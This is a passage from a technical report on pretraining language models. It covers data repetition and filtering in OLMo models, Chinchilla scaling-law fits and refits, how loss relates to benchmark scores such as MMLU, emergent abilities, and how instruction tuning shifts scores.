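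Later research mostly agrees. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that newer pretraining studies find a few passes nearly as good as fresh text, with further passes quickly losing value. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which forecasts when developers will exhaust the supply of human-written text, uses the 2023 results to estimate that repetition multiplies the effective supply by 3 to 15, and treats 5 as realistic. Repetition may help other kinds of model more. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) develops a similar law for models that fill in hidden words throughout a passage instead of predicting the next one.

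Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing some of the repeated text with Python code. At the best proportions, this helped as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involve only ordinary language. OPT's corpus left out the Pile's GitHub code, whereas 4.5% of LLaMA-7B's tokens were code. Nobody has tested whether the code also helped LLaMA-7B.

### One laboratory's 7B models

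Ai2 has released four generations of 7B base models since 2024 and published the training text for each, so outsiders can see what changed. The first MMLU score in the table comes from Gu and colleagues and the second from Ai2. The last two are unweighted averages of the four subject groups in *Olmo 3*, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Release | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | Main text |
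|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | February 2024 | 2.46 | 28.3 | Dolma 1.5, mostly web pages |
| OLMo 1.7-7B | April 2024 | 2.05 | 52 | Dolma 1.7, filtered again, with instruction data |
| OLMo 2 7B | November 2024 | 4.05 | 64.9 | DCLM-Baseline (95% of the main stage) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Late 2025 | 6.1 | 67.6 | Dolma 3, with more maths, code and science papers |

Ai2 trained the first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), on one full pass through a 2-trillion-token sample and part of a second. *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), published two months later, reports a gain of 24 points with 17% fewer tokens. For this model, Ai2 removed nearly half of the Common Crawl text as near-duplicates, filtered the rest with a classifier, and added Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions. After 2 trillion tokens, Ai2 switched for the last 50 billion tokens to a selected mixture that included all of Flan and Wikipedia,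 and lowered the learning rate to zero.

As Gu and colleagues' answer-text scores suggested, most of the 24-point gain came from the format. Flan is a likely cause, but Ai2 also doubled the context length and changed the learning-rate schedule, so the comparison can't show how much Flan contributed. *Dolma* reports that the new corpus improved scores with the same model, which supports the view that the text mattered more than the design.

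OLMo 2 7B processed about twice as many tokens as OLMo 1.7-7B and scored 13 points higher. Nearly all of its main-stage training text came from DCLM-Baseline (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). The 7B model in *DataComp-LM* had already scored 63.7% with 2.6 trillion tokens of similar text, so the change of corpus probably accounts for most of the gain and the extra 1.4 trillion tokens for only a point or two.

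In a smaller change, Ai2 trained a new version of its OLMoE model on the same main-stage text but replaced the final-stage mixture with one rich in question-and-answer text, instructions and maths. The MMLU score rose by 2.1 points, according to *OLMoE* (2024).

Olmo 3 7B was trained on 2 trillion more tokens than OLMo 2 7B, an increase of 50%. Its score rose from 53.2% to 59.7% on MMLU's STEM subjects, and its average on coding tests rose from 10.4% to 30.7%. But its score fell from 82.2% to 77.7% on HellaSwag, from 70.8% to 60.4% on Jeopardy quiz questions and from 37.4% to 32.6% on Natural Questions. The last two require the model to produce a fact without seeing any options, so the newer model recalled fewer such facts. Ai2 had selected the new text with maths, code and science in mind.

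### Do the filters favour exams?

A classifier that gives high scores to clear explanations will select text that resembles exam questions and answers. Filtering this way could raise MMLU scores without making the model much better at other tasks, in which case the token ratios above would overstate the value of the text.

The table in the *DataComp-LM* section allows a rough test, because it lists three scores for each model. We can estimate how many tokens of DCLM-Baseline a 7B model would need to equal Llama-2-7B on each measure by drawing a straight line between neighbouring runs on a logarithmic token scale:

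| Measure | Llama-2-7B's score | Tokens of DCLM-Baseline needed (trillions) | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.8 | 0.21 | About 10 |
| CORE, 22 tests | 49.2 | 0.30 | About 7 |
| EXTENDED, 53 tests | 34.1 | 0.40 | About 5 |

The filter helps more on MMLU, where the ratio is twice as high as on EXTENDED, the broadest set of tests. But a ratio of 5 on EXTENDED's 53 varied tests is still a large general improvement. That ratio may slightly overstate the filter's effect, because the line for EXTENDED runs through the 2.6-trillion-token model, which was trained on extra maths and code.

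The same calculation with the two Comma models gives a ratio of only about 1.5 for MMLU, as Comma would match Llama-2-7B after roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. Comma never matched Llama-2-7B on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend on text about hobbies, sport and personal experience, which their corpus has little of. They also found that exam-like material in the corpus was not the main reason for its MMLU results, since removing a small set of task data lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score only from 29.5% to 28.7%.

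The bias is clearer in FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues found that their classifier kept more pages on education and history and fewer on business, law, entertainment and travel. The unfiltered FineWeb model was better at predicting text from most general websites and social media, while the FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The researchers chose the threshold of 3 partly because it best balanced scores on knowledge tests with scores on others such as HellaSwag.

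Test questions copied into the training data are a separate concern, and removing MMLU matches from DCLM-Baseline did not lower the score. But a filter can favour text that suits an exam without selecting any of its questions. *DataComp-LM* also acknowledges that its models are weaker at code and maths than at understanding language, which it attributes to the focus of the first version.

### How much the design contributes

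Touvron and colleagues tested two changes to LLaMA's design while developing Llama 2. In one test, they trained otherwise identical models on 150 billion tokens with context lengths of about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The longer context helped on tasks with long inputs and made little difference elsewhere. On HellaSwag, for example, the model with the shorter context scored 75.1% and the one with the longer context scored 74.8%.

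The other test, also at 150 billion tokens, compared three forms of attention in 30-billion-parameter models. Ordinary attention scored 28.0% on MMLU, grouped-query attention 26.9%, and multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set of keys and values, 26.5%. Meta wanted to save memory, and the test shows only that grouped-query attention did little harm.

Neither grouped-query attention nor the longer context can explain why Llama-2-7B scored ten points higher than LLaMA-7B. Llama-2-7B does not use grouped-query attention, and the longer context did not improve general benchmarks. The MMLU result for the longer context is weak evidence on its own, because a model scoring near chance can't gain or lose much. But the two 7B models have the same design apart from context length, so almost all of the gap must come from the training text, the number of tokens and the training settings.

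Design changes can affect scores independently of token count. Walsh and colleagues compared OLMo's old tokenizer with a larger one by training a 1B model on 100 billion tokens with each. The larger one raised MMLU, scored on answer text, from 34.8% to 35.2%. Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the learning rate and its schedule until their 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 300 billion tokens of C4, beat Hugging Face's model of the same size, trained on 350 billion, by 4 points on average. On FineWeb-Edu, the same recipe was ahead by less than 1 point.

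OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B differ in design far more than the two Llama models do. No published experiment trains OPT's design on LLaMA's corpus, so we can't measure the combined effect of these differences. If it were as large as the effect of Canon layers, LLaMA-7B's design would have helped as much as training on about 1.4 times as many tokens. That is small next to the 3.3-fold difference in their token counts and the ratios of 5 to 10 that better text produced in models of the same size.

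## What scaling laws predict from a token count

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and token budget. The best-known one predicts that doubling a 6.7-billion-parameter model's budget from 1 trillion tokens to 2 trillion lowers its loss by only about 0.03 nats. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B were trained on those two budgets, and Llama-2-7B scored ten points higher on MMLU. Predicting a score from a token count therefore requires a second formula that relates loss to score, and that relationship changes with the corpus.

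### The three terms of the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other five letters are fitted constants. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model trained to test its predictions.

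The three terms come from splitting the loss into parts. Let f* be the best possible predictor of the text, $f_N$ the best transformer with N parameters, and $\bar f_{N,D}$ the model that training on D tokens actually produces. Then

$$L(\bar f_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \left[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\right] + \left[L(\bar f_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\right]$$

This decomposition always holds because the extra terms cancel. The first part, E, is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because many words could follow a phrase like "She went to the". The fitted E is 1.69 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the true next token. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens.

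Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the size penalty is A/N^α and the token penalty is B/D^β. Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about one half, but the fit gave lower ones, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Doubling the parameters therefore removes about 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the tokens removes about 18% of the token penalty. Halving the token penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens.

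### Twenty tokens per parameter

Training compute is about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles N has to halve D. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Replacing D with C/6N in the formula and setting the slope to zero gives the condition

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Developers call a model with this split compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the split in three ways. They found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute, trained models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and solved the formula. All three methods suggested that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The first method gave 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model, which is the source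 of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gave twice as many tokens for the larger model, 410 billion.

An earlier scaling law from OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, using 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Many large models of the time, including GPT-3, therefore processed about 300 billion tokens, as did all the OPT models. That gave OPT-175B fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the later rule of about 20. OPT-6.7B got about 45, more than twice the rule, but still scored at chance on MMLU.

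DeepMind tested the advice by comparing Chinchilla with its older model Gopher, which had used the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens of nearly the same mixture. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is good evidence that extra tokens can raise MMLU scores, since Chinchilla did better with a quarter of the parameters. DeepMind also changed the optimizer and adjusted the tokenizer, so a little of the gain may come from those changes. The formula gives a loss of 1.993 nats for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, so a predicted drop of less than 0.06 nats accompanied a 7.6-point gain on MMLU.

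### Checking the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated why the formula disagreed with DeepMind's other two methods. They reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a figure, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's color. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

| Constant | Published | Refit |
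|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

Two mistakes caused the difference. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text. Because β is an exponent on token counts around 100 billion, the rounding inflates the token penalty by about 13%. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains the published uncertainty ranges, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

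The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, and the refit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the unrounded DeepMind constants put the optimum at about 280 billion tokens, and the refit puts it at about 140 billion. OPT-6.7B was therefore almost exactly compute-optimal according to the DeepMind constants, but trained for about twice as long as the optimum according to the refit, which is more likely to be right.

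Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a further problem in DeepMind's data. For each of 50 models, the listed parameter count differed from the count they calculated from the model's dimensions, by as much as 15.2%. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time.

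They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number shifted the best ratio to a new value that was the same at every compute budget. Adding a fixed number to every count, or raising the counts for small models while lowering those for large ones, made the best ratio change as the budget grew. Such errors could easily happen, since researchers disagree about whether to count the vocabulary tables, which make up a larger share of a small model.

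*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in finding the best model size by fitting a parabola to losses at a fixed compute budget. It also refits the formula to 217 of the reconstructed runs. Two separate programs agreed to three decimal places when they fitted the losses directly, but the constants changed when they fitted the logarithms of the losses, as DeepMind had done.

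### Predicted losses for a 6.7-billion-parameter model

With the published constants, the size penalty for 6.7 billion parameters is

$$\frac{406.4}{(6.7\times10^{9})^{0.34}} \approx 0.185$$

and the token penalty after 300 billion tokens is

$$\frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 0.251$$

The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.185 + 0.251, or about 2.13 nats. Training on more tokens changes only the last term, which falls to 0.179 at 1 trillion tokens, 0.148 at 2 trillion and 0.084 at 15 trillion. The table lists these predictions beside real models trained on that many tokens. Llama 3 8B has slightly more parameters than the 6.7 billion assumed here, which would lower its predicted loss by about 0.01.

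| Tokens | Predicted loss, published constants | Predicted loss, refit | Model with this budget | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 | OPT-6.7B | 24.6 |
| 1 trillion | 2.05 | 2.09 | LLaMA-7B | 35.1 |
| 2 trillion | 2.02 | 2.07 | Llama-2-7B | 45.3 |
| 15 trillion | 1.96 | 2.03 | Llama 3 8B | 66.5 |

With the published constants, the predicted loss falls by 0.07 nats from OPT's token count to LLaMA's and by only 0.03 from LLaMA's to Llama 2's. The smaller drop raises the typical probability of the true next token from 12.8% to 13.2%. MMLU rose by about ten points at each step, so its gains were not proportional to the predicted drops in loss.

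A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in benchmark score, partly because the loss is an average over every token and few tokens have anything to do with exam questions. Suppose that facts of the kind MMLU tests make up 1% of the text, and that more training raises the probability the model typically gives them from 10% to 50%. The model would do far better on the exam, but its average loss would fall by only 0.01 × ln 5, or 0.016 nats.

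DeepMind's longest runs stopped at about 500 billion tokens, so every row of the table after the first is an extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much such extrapolations can vary. For four published sets of training runs, they fitted the formula in the standard way and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in each set, these fits differed 14-fold to 146-fold in the compute they predicted a model would need to reach a given loss.

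The loss curves are so flat that a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. The two fits in the table differ by only 0.07 nats at 15 trillion tokens. But under the refit, a 6.7-billion-parameter model would still have a loss of 2.00 nats with unlimited tokens, so it could never reach the 1.96 predicted from the published constants.

The formula also describes well-tuned runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted it to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. The share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If that trend continues, good settings should be easier to find at 7 billion. The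 researchers limit their advice to work that changes the model and keeps the data the same.

### Why the losses belong to one corpus

The predicted losses apply to DeepMind's text, which was 45% filtered web pages, 30% books, 10% C4, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. E measures how unpredictable that mixture is when split into tokens by DeepMind's tokenizer. Neither OPT nor the Llama models were trained on that mixture.

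Changing the tokenizer can change the loss per token more than extra training does. At the earlier estimates of 4.4 bytes per OPT token and 3.8 per LLaMA token, a loss of 2.05 per LLaMA token is equivalent to about 2.37 per OPT token for models that predict text equally well. That difference is ten times the gain predicted from increasing LLaMA-7B's token count to Llama-2-7B's.

Loss also depends on the corpus, and LLaMA's published training curves allow a rough check. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, read the losses off Meta's figures. LLaMA-65B's loss seems to have fallen to 1.8 within the first tenth of its run, or about 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 2.09 for a model of that size after that many tokens. LLaMA's text may have been easier to predict, so the lower loss doesn't show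 that LLaMA-65B was a better model than the formula predicts.

The advice on how to split compute between parameters and tokens transfers to other datasets better than the predicted losses do. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the valley method on C4 and on GitHub code, and in both cases parameters and tokens had to grow at roughly the same rate. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters can still depend on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that a model needs fewer tokens per parameter when the data is higher quality.

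### Why Meta trained far past the optimum

At 20 tokens per parameter, a 6.7-billion-parameter model should train on about 134 billion tokens. LLaMA-7B trained on about 7 times that many, Llama-2-7B on about 15 times, and Llama 3 8B on more than 90 times its own optimum. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues explained that they trained past the optimum because the rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss but ignores the compute needed to run it afterwards. They noted that DeepMind recommended 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, while their 7B model was still improving after 1 trillion.

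The refit constants predict a loss of 2.07 nats for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 19 billion parameters and 376 billion tokens, using 53% as much training compute. But it would need about 2.8 times as much compute to run, and at 16 bits per parameter it would take up about 38 gigabytes instead of 13.

Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, because training also calculates adjustments to the model's weights. At that ratio, the smaller model would make up for its extra training compute after processing about 1.6 trillion tokens for its users. That is not a lot for a popular model, since a million people would reach it by using 1.6 million tokens each.

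A developer who trains for this long needs to know whether the law still holds. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three corpora with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M:

$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

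Here η is half of α, and a and b are new constants. At a fixed compute budget, more tokens per parameter means a smaller model, so the term with a grows while the term with b shrinks. M moves the curve up or down without changing how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Gadre and colleagues used only models with up to 411 million parameters to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model after 900 billion tokens, and were accurate to within 0.7%. That run had 640 tokens per parameter, about twice Llama-2-7B's ratio, and used 300 times as much compute as all the runs used to make the prediction. The law therefore seems to hold for long training on a single corpus.

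### From loss to test score

The same researchers also built the second link. They plotted the average error on a set of tests against the loss and found that it followed

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At high losses the exponential is close to zero and the error stays near ε. As the loss falls, each further drop of 0.01 nats removes more errors than the last. Chaining this to the law for loss gives a prediction of test error from compute and token count.

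The chained prediction was very accurate for averages. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens of RedPajama, the predicted average error over 17 tests was within 0.05% of the measured one. Predictions for single tests were much less accurate. For HellaSwag, they were off by 26% on RedPajama and by about 80% on the other two corpora. The accuracy for averages also depended on the single 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit. Without it, the error in the RedPajama prediction grew from 0.05% to 10.64%.

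MMLU was not among the 17 tests. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tests and kept those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by ten points. Their models scored close to chance on MMLU, and the team left harder tests like it to future work.

Du and colleagues studied how scores on MMLU and other tests relate to a model's loss. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On each of 12 tests, models with the same loss had nearly the same score, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, with a rank correlation of −0.996. MMLU scores stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose, and the correlation was weaker, at −0.804.

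They also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters from scratch on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. All of them stayed close to chance on MMLU, as OPT-6.7B did after 300 billion tokens.

Combining this threshold with the Chinchilla formula leads to a wrong conclusion about OPT-6.7B. The formula predicts a loss of 2.13 nats for the model's size and token budget, which is below 2.2 and would put the model above chance. The two numbers come from different text and different tokenizers, and Du and colleagues warn that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable.

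### The corpus sets the link

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which parts of a training recipe change the link between losses. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, some from models of about 420 million parameters that they trained themselves and others from downloaded models. For each checkpoint they compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, including MMLU's. The two losses followed a curve of the form

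$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\left(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}}\right)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where each E is the lowest loss that a model can reach on that material, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one thing at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the tokenizer moved the curve a little. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design without attention, hardly moved it, and changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had little or no effect. Changing the training corpus moved it a lot. Even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly.

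This helps to explain the token ratios in the earlier experiments. If models trained on the same text have the same scores whenever they have the same loss, a better model design has the same effect as extra tokens, and Canon layers can be described as equivalent to 1.4 times as many. A better corpus changes the relation between loss and scores, so the number of extra tokens it is equivalent to depends on the test. DCLM-Baseline needed about a tenth of Llama-2-7B's tokens to match it on MMLU but about a fifth on the broadest set of tests. OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B were trained on different corpora, so knowing their exact losses on a shared text would not be enough to predict their scores. The main limitation is that most of these experiments used models far smaller than 7 billion parameters.

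A link between loss and benchmark scores that was fitted on one corpus can also fail on that same corpus. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues started with. Only 18 of them (39%) showed scores improving smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse, went up and down, or jumped suddenly.

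The text used to measure loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama had the same relation between loss and HellaSwag score. When they measured it on programming code, the C4 models seemed to score much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which training corpus looked better.

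They also compared results on ten tests that two separate projects had run. MMLU scores rose as the loss fell in both projects, but the trends differed greatly in shape and noise. CommonsenseQA scores fluctuated in one project and improved steadily in the other, which had used more answer options. Most of these models were too small to do well on MMLU, so better methods or larger models might show a more regular relationship between loss and scores.

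### Are the sudden gains real?

Researchers call it an emergent ability when MMLU scores stay at chance for hundreds of billions of tokens and then climb. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". If these jumps are real, small training runs can't predict them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps often come from how researchers score the test, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Suppose a task counts an answer as right only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 80% to 90% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer jumps from 11% to 35% to 60%.

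Letter scoring on MMLU needs only one token, so errors don't multiply in this way. But a rising probability for the correct letter still earns nothing until it overtakes the others. Du and colleagues therefore scored their checkpoints with two smoother measures. One is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's four probabilities and the right answer, for which the correct option counts as 1 and the rest as 0. Lower is better, and a model that gives every option 25% scores

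$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3\times(0.25)^2 = 0.75$$

On four-option questions, a model that gives every option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and one that always gives A 70% and the others 10% scores about 1.02, although both are right a quarter of the time. The score can therefore improve just because a model stops favoring one letter. Du and colleagues saw the score fall early in training, but it didn't drop below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until then, so a smoother measure didn't remove the jump on MMLU.

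Smoother measures that still score letter choices can't distinguish a jump in knowledge from a jump in the ability to answer with letters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead measured the loss on the wording of the correct answer, with no options listed, and it fell smoothly. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, but its loss on the test's answers still followed the curve. This fits the earlier evidence that models gain knowledge steadily and learn the lettered format late.

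Two other results from Du and colleagues count against an explanation based on format alone. Scores on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice prompts much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems with no options, began to rise at the same loss as MMLU scores. Du and colleagues suggest that question difficulty explains the difference. Both difficulty and format could delay gains on an exam like MMLU.

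More recent work has found sudden changes in measures other than exam scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found that several continuous measures of small models, such as word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers mixed invented biographies into a large web corpus. Models learned the biographical facts only above a certain size and only when the biographies made up a large enough share of the text. Both thresholds were sharp, even in the loss. The survey also cites complexity researchers who argue that no score curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent, because that depends on the mechanism inside the model.

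If the biography result also holds for real facts in 7B models, Meta's up-sampling of factual sources for Llama 2 could have mattered as much as the extra tokens.

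## Fine-tuning studies on these models

Instruction tuning raised OPT-30B's five-shot MMLU score from 26.1% to 43.2% with no further pretraining. This gain is larger than the one from OPT-6.7B to LLaMA-7B or from LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B. Many academic studies fine-tune one of Meta's base models and then compare scores, so their results depend on both what the model learned in pretraining and how much of it fine-tuning brought out.

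### Cheap starting points

The best-known study is *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which appeared within weeks of LLaMA's release. It fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for less than $600 on 52,000 instructions with responses, generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In a preliminary test on single instructions, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003. Vicuna fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations that people had shared on the site ShareGPT.

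Other researchers made fine-tuning cheaper still. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

An attention matrix in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. A low-rank correction BA, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, has about 131,000 numbers to train, or 0.8% as many. The method in *QLoRA* (2023) also stores the frozen weights at 4 bits each, which shrinks LLaMA-7B from about 13 gigabytes to a little over 3. *QA-LoRA* (2023) reports experiments on both LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, each using one GPU.

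In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,991 language tasks written as instructions and used them to tune OPT models with 1.3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. They did not tune the 6.7B model.

Reliable figures on how many papers use these models are hard to find. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 29,979 stars (bookmarks) and 4,053 forks (copies) for Alpaca's code in May 2025. These numbers show wide interest but don't measure how many studies use the models.

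Researchers were still using the Llama 2 models in 2025. In *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models*, Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort short texts by which of 16 United Nations development goals they concern. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B came first, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.4%. Llama 3 8B, which was pretrained on 7.5 times as many tokens, scored 86.7% after fine-tuning, slightly below BERT, a 2018 model. The two Llamas also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token count either.

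Llama-2-7B also appears in Abdallah and colleagues' 2026 tests of popular wrong answers. But recent work on pretraining length mostly uses newer models such as OLMo, SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints.

### How far instruction tuning moves MMLU

The table shows five-shot MMLU scores before and after instruction tuning. The OPT, T5 and PaLM figures come from Iyer and colleagues, and the untuned LLaMA figures from Meta. The tuned scores for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B are QLoRA results listed in *EfficientQAT* (2024). T5 and PaLM are Google models.

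| Base model | Tuning data | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | OPT-IML, 1,991 tasks | 25.9 | 29.5 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 35.1 | 38.4 | 3.3 |
| T5 11B | Flan, 1,836 tasks | 25.9 | 54.9 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 46.9 | 48.4 | 1.5 |
| OPT-30B | OPT-IML, 1,991 tasks | 26.1 | 43.2 | 17.1 |
| PaLM-62B | Flan, 1,836 tasks | 55.1 | 59.6 | 4.5 |
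| LLaMA-65B | Same protocol as Flan | 63.4 | 68.9 | 5.5 |
| OPT-175B | OPT-IML, 1,991 tasks | 34.2 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| PaLM-540B | Flan, 1,836 tasks | 71.3 | 73.5 | 2.2 |

T5 11B and OPT-30B, which had scored at chance level, gained the most, and models that could already answer by letter gained the least. We would expect this if tuning mostly teaches the format. OPT-1.3B is an exception, since it started at chance and gained under 4 points, probably because such a small model had little knowledge to draw out.

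LLaMA-7B's gain of 3.3 points depends heavily on the method. The same model tuned on the same data with a variant called IR-QLoRA scored 40.8%. The QLoRA-tuned model scored 36.0% when compressed with GPTQ to 4 bits per weight, and 25.8% at 2 bits. These scores span 15 points with identical pretraining, more than the gap between LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B.

### Learning the format or learning facts

Alpaca's examples could hardly have taught LLaMA-7B many new facts. If they average 100 tokens, the whole set is about 5 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the tokens the model processed in pretraining. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) lists two requirements for successful instruction tuning: a pretrained model that already holds a vast amount of knowledge, and a varied set of instructions.

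The tuning data for OPT-IML includes examples of choosing from a list. In one task, the model is given the statement that a terrorist set off a bomb and has to pick the more likely of two effects. One version of the prompt numbers the effects and asks for "1" or "2". Letter scoring requires the same matching of answers to labels.

Tuning also changed the effect of including solved examples in the prompt. Untuned OPT-175B scored 27.3% on MMLU without examples and 34.2% with five. The tuned version scored 49.1% without examples and 47.1% with five, so the examples no longer helped. A model that has learned to answer such questions through tuning gains less from examples of the format.

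The clearest evidence comes from running the same tests with different prompts. Iyer and colleagues used the prompts from the original OPT paper, which researchers had refined for GPT-3, and also averaged scores over collections of ordinary prompts. The scores below are for the 175B model without solved examples in the prompt. In StoryCloze, the model chooses the right ending to a short story.

| Test | Prompts | OPT-175B | After tuning | Gain |
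|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | OPT's own | 82.9 | 83.3 | 0.4 |
| StoryCloze | Average of a collection | 57.0 | 95.0 | 38.0 |
| ARC-Easy | OPT's own | 67.0 | 70.8 | 3.8 |
| ARC-Easy | Average of a collection | 39.4 | 80.5 | 41.1 |

Tuning added about 40 points on both StoryCloze and ARC-Easy with ordinary prompts, but almost nothing on StoryCloze and about 4 points on ARC-Easy with prompts that already suited the untuned model. The untuned model could evidently answer many of the questions correctly, but only if they came in a familiar form.

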